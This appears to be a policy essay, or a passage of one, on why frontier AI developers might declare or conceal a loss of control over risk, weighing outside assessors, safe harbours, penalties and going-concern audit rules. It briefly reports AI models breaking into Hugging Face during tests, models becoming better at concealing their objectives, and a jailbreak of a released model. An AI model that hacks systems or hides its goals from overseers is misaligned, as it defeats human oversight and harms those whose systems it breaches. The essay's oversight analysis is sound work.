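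If the AI industry worked like this, nobody would need declarations, because a developer's failure to publish proof of control would do the same job. The result rests on five premises, and most of them are shaky for AI:

- *The developer knows its risk, and listeners know that it knows.* This fails. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on risks. Companies may also misread what they see, as OpenAI did for nearly two months before it understood what its agents were doing.
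- *The developer can prove its claims and cannot fake the proof.* This mostly fails, since outsiders cannot rerun tests on a model that only the company has.
- *Publishing the proof costs nothing.* This fails too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer can therefore have an innocent reason for withholding evidence.
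- *Listeners notice silence and assume the worst.* This holds only where a statement is due. People would notice if Anthropic skipped a Risk Report, but they cannot notice the absence of a declaration that had no date.
- *The developer wants to look safe, and listeners know it.* People who accuse AI companies of hype dispute exactly this.

The argument is weakened most when the premise about knowledge is false. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered listeners who cannot tell whether a company has any information to disclose. If the example also included five developers that had never measured their risks, again ranging from 1% to 5%, those five would have nothing to publish. If the measured developers at 4% and 5% also stayed silent, the average risk among the seven silent developers would be 24 ÷ 7, or about 3.4%. The measured developer at 3% would still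 gain by publishing, but the ones at 4% and 5% would look safer by staying silent, because listeners could not distinguish them from the developers that had never measured their risks.

This is another reason for the evidence standard, under which a developer that has not measured its risk has that fact to disclose. Listeners would still need to know that the developer was required to reach a finding, and by what date.

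### The charge of hype

Some critics think AI companies like to look dangerous. Calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful, which may impress investors, and frightened legislators may write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Sceptics can also point to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company released only a much smaller version, citing fears of misuse, but it released the largest version nine months later.

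If the critics are right, the true rate of false warnings is closer to the example's 30% than to its 5%. The listener should then raise their estimate of the chance that the risk is out of control by a smaller amount, from 10% to 18%. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies issued it more often when the risk was under control than when it wasn't, which is a much bolder claim than saying they exaggerate.

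Collman and colleagues argue that companies instead have an incentive to understate risk, because an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investment and lead policymakers to ask whether frontier developers should exist at all. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to end in disaster. The same company can have incentives both to exaggerate risk and to understate it. It may talk up the dangers of AI in general, or of a model two years away, while playing down the dangers of the model it is selling now.

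A declaration admits that a company's safeguards for its own systems are inadequate. Few business customers would find that attractive, so the charge of hype applies much more strongly to announcements of dangerous capabilities than to a declaration. The charge still has some force, because the Hugging Face breach embarrassed OpenAI but also showed how well its models could hack.

The accusation about rules is harder to test. In the same November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. A market leader that wanted to hold back its rivals might ask for such limits, and so might a company that was sincerely frightened, so the request alone is very weak evidence of which one Anthropic is. Whether a company accepts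 the burden before its rivals have to is better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to do so, and version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This is modest evidence against the accusation, since such a recommendation is easy to write, but embedded evaluators do require a company to give up some secrecy.

### Shutting down as a signal

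The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* takes the logic of costly signals to its limit by proposing that one frontier developer, no matter which, close and announce that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe and does not want to build the thing that kills everyone. The premise is that governments could hardly ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars to say this. By the essay's count, at least three AI companies have said something like "we might prefer to slow down, but others would race ahead." If one of them stopped, the rest might take it as evidence that coordination was possible.

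According to the essay, a shutdown probably would not bring about good regulation by itself, but it would be better than the current strategy of racing while doing some safety research. In response to the objection that a careful company would have to abandon its research, the essay argues that this research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over. The company could also spend its remaining money on safety and coordination, using existing models or access that other developers agree to give.

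Commenters on the essay objected that people might conclude the company had closed because it could not win the race, that its staff might move to competitors, and that the US government might demand its models and chips. One commenter worried that Anthropic in particular would seem to be giving in to the White House, with which it was in conflict. Another imagined a rival's chief executive announcing the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and inviting investors to back a company with a new safety technique. Nobody in the discussion could name a company that had closed for a comparable reason. The nearest case they found was the clothing company Patagonia, which in 2022 transferred most of its stock to a non-profit that funds climate causes.

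The objection about losing the race is the most serious for credibility, because a company that is losing might sacrifice nothing by shutting down. The objection would be weak if the company closed while it was leading and profitable. The imagined rival affects how people respond to the signal more than whether they believe it.

Even a believable shutdown would be a poor warning system. Suppose that developers would shut down in 1% of cases where they had lost control of the risk and in 0.01% of cases where they had not. A shutdown would raise a listener's estimate that the developer had lost control from 10% to 92%. But 99 of every 100 developers that had lost control would not shut down, and without a shutdown the estimate would fall only to 9.9%. A shutdown is also hard to reverse, whereas a company can withdraw a declaration once its safeguards are adequate again.

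Several commenters preferred a smaller step, such as no longer training larger models but still selling existing ones. This would be a weaker signal because the company would keep its revenue for a while, but companies are more likely to take this step. The essay's best contribution may be its questions for people who think a company should shut down in some circumstances but not yet. They should say which circumstances, how anyone would recognise them, and why the company would follow through. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't address any of these questions.

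### Tying the company's hands

A company can answer those questions by fixing the wording of a declaration and its triggers in advance. It then has less room to choose a softer phrase on the day, or to decide that the evidence doesn't quite count. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz argues that the fixed safety levels in Anthropic's earlier policy were valuable to outsiders for this reason. Anthropic had to do what it had promised, even if that hurt the company, or admit that it had not. The new policy asks for a "strong argument" instead, and Anthropic judges whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz writes that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough.

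Preset triggers help mainly by making silence more informative. In the first example, if they raised the chance that a developer declares a real loss of control from 60% to 90%, and the chance of a false declaration stayed at 5%, a declaration would raise the listener's estimate that control had been lost to 67%, and silence would lower it to about 1%. Nuclear plants show how to choose such triggers and how they can go wrong.

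Attaching an immediate burden to a declaration, such as requiring the company to halt the affected work, can make it more believable but also deter companies in real trouble from declaring. Suppose the burden cut the share of developers not in trouble who declare falsely from 5% to 1%, but also cut the share of developers in trouble who declare from 60% to 20%. A declaration would then be more convincing, with a 69% chance of being true, but 80 of the 100 developers in trouble would keep quiet. A declaration should therefore require only what a company in real trouble would have to do anyway, such as stopping the work that its safeguards can't handle.

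The company must also be able to afford the cost. Anthropic once promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. Collman and colleagues point out that it later dropped this promise, which no other company's framework contained. Mowshowitz thinks nothing left in version 3.0 ensures that Anthropic stays able to pause.

Having named officers sign a statement can also make it more believable, because they personally have something to lose if it is false. US law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They could regularly sign a dated statement that the company can show each named risk is within its limit. If either refused, the missing signature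 would be visible, unlike a declaration that was never made. Anthropic also promises to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, so many colleagues would be in a position to know if an officer signed something false.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Even with signatures and triggers, the company still controls the information behind a declaration. An independent assessor with access to the developer's systems can check a declaration or notice when one should have been made but wasn't. This helps listeners only if the assessor is free to tell them what it finds.

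In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. When a post published on those terms is reassuring, readers cannot tell whether the assessor found nothing worrying or the company removed something.

In September, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. That month OpenAI also set out seven principles for assessors, including that the company should have time to fix the problems they find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

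Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. For six weeks from early December, they can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

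If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report. Transluce controls the text of the public version, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so.

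Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has a longer pilot in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

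That last right is valuable because it makes OpenAI's silence on a particular question public, so people can draw their own conclusions. But OpenAI still controls much of how the questions arise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

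The assessors also differ in independence. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access, which seems closer to what a listener needs.

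Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this is the restriction that most damages a declaration's credibility. Both of the summer's alarms at OpenAI concerned models it had not released: the research model in the Hugging Face breach and Astra in early August. If Transluce found that OpenAI could not control such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

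### External review at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, meaning that it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Its officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether redactions are significant, meaning that they would prevent an outside researcher from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic also selects the reviewers, in consultation with the board and the Trust. The reviewing organisation must have no financial stake in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. Its reviewers and their superiors must have no financial stake in Anthropic or close personal relationships there.

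The publication terms are generous. Reviewers see a version with almost no redactions and comment publicly on whether the published version's redactions are reasonable. They may also criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, but may not disclose confidential information. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days of sending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by the time reviewers receive it, so a reviewer can embarrass the company over its decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic has since revised some of these rules, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to redaction, governance and review.

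In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish its results. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

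This is good evidence that an assessor can publicly contradict a company on the question that would determine whether a trigger has been met. It also makes METR's agreement about the low risk more believable. But the review appeared 83 days after Anthropic's report, and nearly four months after the date it assessed. To confirm or dispute a declaration, an assessor would need to be inside the company already, with permission to publish a short finding before the full report is ready.

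## Why a developer would rather say nothing

Assessors and signatures can make a declaration easier to believe, but a company still has to be willing to make one. Declaring hurts the company immediately, while staying silent may not hurt it at all if the problem never comes out.

### Customers, investors and rivals

A bank that has built Claude into its software can switch to another company's model fairly quickly, but Anthropic can't cut its own costs nearly as fast. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to computing power. A declaration that drove customers away might therefore cause a financial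 crisis by itself, as an auditor's warning can.

Anthropic is in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with Claude. In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, it warned that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A statement that Anthropic could not control Claude would presumably worry customers more.

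It is less clear how investors would react. In the same prospectus, Anthropic told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It still raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. The shares began trading on November 19 at 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Investors also did not seem to mind when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts its valuation at $380 billion that month, and by May it was $965 billion.

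General warnings of danger evidently don't deter investors, perhaps because they are used to them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. A declaration, however, would be news of a specific risk on a specific day. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects failures of AI agents to affect investors through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower deployment and lost trust. A 10% fall from the November peak would erase $200 billion in value.

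Much of what the company lost by making such a declaration would go to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. He counts this as a poor quarter and blames it largely on models that had fallen behind in practice. If revenue stayed flat the next quarter instead of growing another 45%, Anthropic would take in $7.6 billion less (16.8 × 0.45). He also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Declaring a loss of control would probably interrupt that work.

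Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A company can absorb a delay like this without giving customers a reason to leave. Publicly admitting that it no longer controls its risk could give them one, especially if no other company does the same. It would then bear all the commercial harm, while everyone would share any benefit from a more cautious industry. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause for much the same reason.

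### Lawsuits and securities law

In US courts, plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it. A plaintiff alleging negligence has to show that the company didn't take reasonable care, and a declaration would be evidence that it knew its safeguards were inadequate. If the company had kept running the model anyway, the declaration might also help the plaintiff win punitive damages. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, since defendants might otherwise avoid making them. The rule probably wouldn't protect a statement that repairs are needed.

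Once a company has listed its shares, investors can sue too. Suppose a developer rates a risk as "low" in August, then declares in December that it cannot show the risk is low. The share price falls, and people who bought shares between the two statements claim that the August rating misled them. The declaration caused their loss and is also some of their evidence. Each reassuring report therefore makes a later admission more expensive. US securities law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not statements made in an initial public offering or statements of present fact, and a declaration is mostly a statement of present fact.

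Silence also has legal risks. Federal appeals judges have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a data-privacy problem as merely possible when, the investors alleged, it had already happened. A developer that knows it has lost control of a risk therefore risks being sued if it keeps telling investors that it "could" lose control. But the US Supreme Court decided in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements. Silence counts only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Oddly, this means a developer that regularly publishes risk ratings has more to correct than one that publishes nothing.

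The State of AI predicted that Anthropic's prospectus would describe catastrophic risk in the usual language of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic was franker, telling investors that misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" and disclosing its models' break-ins during tests. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot. Its warnings about losing control all concern what might happen, so Anthropic has not declared in them that it has lost control.

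### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also quickly disrupt a developer's business. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

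The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that experts at Amazon had found a jailbreak. A senior official blamed the export control order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the first call had contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

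*Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse the decision. The government first allowed Mythos 5 back for over 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. DW adds that OpenAI also received a request, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

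Outsiders found the jailbreak, and Anthropic maintained throughout that its safeguards were strong, so it was not punished for confessing. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic would have done better to take the problem more seriously at the start, which is an argument for candour.

Another developer could easily conclude from Anthropic's experience that it is safer to say nothing. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, but the government showed it no visible leniency and forced two commercial models off the market without giving it a detailed reason. Anthropic could at least argue that the flaw was trivial, but a developer that had just declared a risk uncontrolled would already have given up that argument.

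Anthropic told investors that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has some grounds for this concern, because the government designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models. A federal court called the government's actions retaliatory in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

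### South Africa and Omicron

A clearer case of someone suffering for a disclosure comes from outside AI. On November 24, 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Within two days Britain and the European Union moved to restrict travel from southern Africa, and the United States followed on November 29. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

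Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so the variant was in Europe before South Africa reported it. The travel bans still applied to the countries whose scientists had found it first. A developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and reports what it finds could likewise be penalised, while rivals that search less keep selling theirs.

A developer deserves less sympathy than South Africa because it built the thing it is warning about. Restrictions may also be more useful for a developer. The travel bans could only slow a virus that had already spread, but switching off a model that runs only on the company's own computers can remove most of the danger. The example therefore doesn't show that governments should leave a declaring company alone, but they should avoid treating it worse than a company that has the same problem and keeps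 quiet.

### Staff, and the temptation not to look

A declaration might demoralise employees, many of whom own shares, and rivals would try to hire them. But silence can also drive people out. Axios reports that by August OpenAI had lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause that month. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit before the share offering, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". A declaration may well be better than silence for the morale of the people a developer most needs to regain control, provided they don't fear retaliation.

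The easiest way for a developer to avoid having to declare that it no longer controls its risk is not to find out. A company that hasn't run a test has no bad result for plaintiffs to obtain or employees to leak. A developer can also fail to find out without meaning to. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

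### When silence is cheaper

A company that cares only about its own losses will declare if

cost of declaring < chance of exposure × loss on exposure

A developer that declares it no longer controls its risk loses customers and faces lawsuits and whatever action the government takes. If it says nothing and is found out, it faces much the same consequences, plus the damage from having hidden the problem.

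Suppose declaring would cost a company $50 billion, while staying silent would carry a 20% chance that the problem comes out anyway and costs it $100 billion. The expected cost of silence is 0.20 × $100 billion = $20 billion, so the company says nothing. It would speak only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 50%.

This may help explain why developers have been more open about break-ins than about the general state of their controls. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its part secret for long. If a developer were losing control of a model that only its employees use, the chance of exposure might be quite low.

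Two legal changes could give a developer more reason to declare: a safe harbour, which shields a company from some liability if it discloses in a set way, and a penalty for concealing a loss of control. In the table, the safe harbour cuts the cost of declaring to $20 billion, and the penalty is $50 billion, which the company pays only if somebody exposes the concealment.

| Arrangement | Cost of declaring | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper course |
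|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50 billion | 0.20 × 100 = $20 billion | Silence |
| Safe harbour only | $20 billion | 0.20 × 100 = $20 billion | Neither |
| Penalty only | $50 billion | 0.20 × (100 + 50) = $30 billion | Silence |
| Both | $20 billion | 0.20 × (100 + 50) = $30 billion | Speaking |
| Neither, but outside assessors raise the chance of exposure to 60% | $50 billion | 0.60 × 100 = $60 billion | Speaking |

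With these figures, neither legal change is enough by itself. A penalty alone would have to exceed $150 billion. Letting assessors publish their findings would reduce what a developer loses by speaking, without any change to liability. This is one more reason to worry about OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models.

The figures are illustrative. $50 billion is 2.5% of Anthropic's value at its November peak, and the true cost of a declaration might be several times that. If the other amounts grew in proportion, the company would make the same choices.

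The calculation also omits the harm to people outside the company. If an uncontrolled model had a 1% chance of causing them $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $200 billion. A declaration that led people to halve that chance would reduce the expected harm by $100 billion, twice the company's loss in the first row. Some of the company's loss would not be a loss to society, because the customers who left would buy from another company.

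Courts cannot make a company bear all of this harm, since it cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to the public, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them. This would give the omitted harm a place in a formal document, but the company would still lose as much by speaking.

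### Reasons to speak

Developers do have some reasons of their own to be candid. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so being caught in a cover-up could hurt it more than it would hurt a company without that reputation. But declaring that it has lost control of its risk may also hurt Anthropic more, because customers who chose it for its safety might feel let down either way.

A developer may also hope that its warning will lead to rules that bind its rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its programme for pacing AI to apply to the whole industry. If a declaration led to such rules, the company would lose less ground than the sum implies. But customers can leave within weeks, while legislation takes months or years. The government's order in June also applied only to Anthropic's models.

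Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. Shareholders would therefore find it harder to argue that the board had a duty to protect the share price by keeping quiet, though this legal form doesn't require the board to speak up.

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that business and political pressure would not set the company's pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Anthropic paused general releases eleven days later. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes the harder test of whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test, because it announced its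 pause soon after raising a record sum.

### Safe harbours and penalties

A safe harbour for declarations could stop plaintiffs from using the statement to prove fault, and stop investors from suing if an honest declaration caused the share price to fall. It could also give the company a fair hearing and require the government to explain its concerns before imposing anything beyond urgent measures. Anthropic asked for roughly this in June, when it called for a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

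But no law can stop customers from leaving. If lawsuits and government action made up only $10 billion of the $50 billion, even a perfect safe harbour would leave a cost of $40 billion. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $100 billion before speaking became cheaper than staying silent. A safe harbour is worth having if fear of the law is what keeps developers quiet, but nobody outside the companies knows how much that fear influences them.

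Existing penalties are much smaller than the one in the table. California's frontier AI law of 2025 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, one fifty-thousandth as much. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would be about $2 billion a year. With a 20% chance of exposure, a fine of that size adds $0.4 billion to the expected cost of silence.

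Larger penalties can backfire if they apply only to companies that knew about the risk. Suppose a developer has lost control of a risk and faces a $50 billion penalty for knowingly concealing it, with no safe harbour. If it investigates, it finds the problem and hides it, at an expected cost of $30 billion. If it never investigates, it cannot be guilty of knowing concealment, and its expected cost falls to $20 billion. The law should therefore require developers to run specified tests, and should punish failure to run them as severely as concealment. A developer that declares it cannot measure a risk should get the same protection as one that declares the risk too high.

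### Named officers and joint declarations

Even an enormous fine falls mainly on shareholders, whereas a duty on named officers would fall on the people who decide whether to speak. Under US law, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face up to 20 years in prison. An officer with a similar duty to declare would have to weigh the company's $50 billion against the risk of prison, and many would probably choose to speak. They would also have a strong reason not to read alarming memos, so the duty should cover reasonable inquiry as well as honesty, and staff should have a recorded way to report findings to the officer.

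If several developers have the same problem, they could declare it together, so that none of them loses customers to the others. They already cooperate in milder ways. According to Axios, all the frontier companies signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier". After the June suspension, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks.

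Antitrust law limits how far developers can coordinate. Competitors that agree to delay products are agreeing to restrict supply, which may be illegal even if their intentions are good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept the dangers of competition as a defense. Companies have much more freedom to petition the government together, and they can usually share technical findings about safety if they don't discuss prices or release plans. The safest arrangement is probably for developers to agree on the wording of a declaration and the tests behind it, and for each to reach its own finding. They would need an explicit exemption from Congress to agree to stop together.

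Another weakness of joint declarations is that they have to wait until the least willing company agrees. They also don't help a developer whose rivals do have their models under control, even though the public may need that developer's declaration most.

### Would a safe harbour reward recklessness?

If a company can lose control, confess and escape most of the consequences, it has less reason to be careful. Whether this happens depends on how generous the safe harbour is. In the first row of the table, a company in trouble keeps quiet and expects to lose $20 billion. With both legal changes, it declares and loses the same amount, so it has as much reason as before to spend money on avoiding trouble.

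If the safe harbour cut the cost of declaring to $5 billion, the objection would be correct, because getting into trouble would become much cheaper. But lawmakers could also make getting into trouble more expensive. With a penalty of $100 billion, the expected cost of silence would be 0.20 × $200 billion = $40 billion. The company would still declare if doing so cost $30 billion, and it would have a stronger reason than before to stay out of trouble.

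Aviation already has a safe harbour for people who report their own mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to a scheme run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator may still record the violation. The scheme does not give this protection for deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents. A safe harbour for AI developers could likewise protect the declaration but leave the company liable for any harm it caused, provided that the victims proved fault with other evidence. It should exclude a developer that had knowingly switched off a required safeguard, and one that withheld its finding until a journalist asked about it, because by then exposure is almost certain and the company needs no further incentive to speak.

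## Going-concern warnings and the duty to declare doubt

If the managers of an American company find it likely that it will be unable to pay what it owes over the coming year, they already have a duty to say so in its financial statements, even though the news may ruin the company. Lenders, customers and rivals can read this disclosure. It is called a going-concern warning because accountants call a company that can stay in business a going concern. An auditor then makes a separate assessment.

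### How the rule works

The US rule for managers is section 205-40 of the accounting code. KPMG's handbook *Going concern* (2025) explains that managers first work out what the company has, what it owes and when each debt falls due. If it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts on time during the year after the statements are issued, there is substantial doubt. Managers must consider everything they know and everything they could find out without undue cost and effort, according to Mosco and Crowley's *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern*.

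Managers then ask whether their plans remove the doubt. Suppose a chain of shops has $30 million in cash, expects to earn another $5 million, and must repay a $50 million loan in September, so it is $15 million short. Its managers hope to sell a warehouse for $20 million. They may count the sale only if the company approved it before issuing the statements and if it will probably go through within the year and raise enough money. A signed contract with a buyer might meet these conditions, but a hope that investors will put in more money probably wouldn't, because that decision is up to the investors.

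If the managers never had substantial doubt, they need not disclose anything. If they had substantial doubt but their plans resolved it, they must still disclose the problem and the plans. If the doubt remains, they must say so explicitly, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASB Defines Management's Going Concern Assessment and Disclosure Responsibilities* (2014). The company continues to operate and keeps its books as before.

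The auditor of a listed company follows *AS 2415*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees such auditors. The auditor's assessment covers at most one year from the date of the accounts. For accounts dated December 31 and issued on March 1, the auditor can stop at the following December 31, while the managers have to look two months further. An auditor who still has substantial doubt after examining the managers' plans must use the words "substantial doubt". The auditor can't make the statement conditional, for example by saying that there is substantial doubt unless the company finds new funding.

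Many auditors outside the US follow an international standard, ISA 570. The IAASB (2025), which writes it, revised it after corporate failures led people to question auditors' work. The new text, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It requires auditors to look for worrying conditions before they consider any plans to address them, and forbids them from designing their checks to favour evidence that supports the managers.

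| | US managers (ASC 205-40) | US auditors (AS 2415) | International auditors (revised ISA 570) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Company will probably be unable to pay its debts on time | "Substantial doubt", with no definition | "Material uncertainty" that may cast significant doubt |
| Period | One year from issue of the accounts | Up to one year from the date of the accounts | At least twelve months from approval of the accounts |
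| Wording if doubt remains | Express statement of substantial doubt | "Substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern" | Section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern" |
| Wording if there is no doubt | None | None | Section headed "Going Concern", stating that the auditor found no material uncertainty |

The bottom row matters most for an AI declaration. The PCAOB cautions readers not to take the absence of a warning as assurance, but many surely do. The revised ISA 570 requires an auditor with no concerns to say so in writing and to add that the statement is not a guarantee, so an auditor who no longer believes the statement can't simply leave the subject out.

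### How often the warnings are right

*Auditor Reporting on Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson et al., 2013) reviewed the research up to about 2012. Close to half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning from their auditor, and 80% to 90% of the companies that did receive a warning survived the next year.

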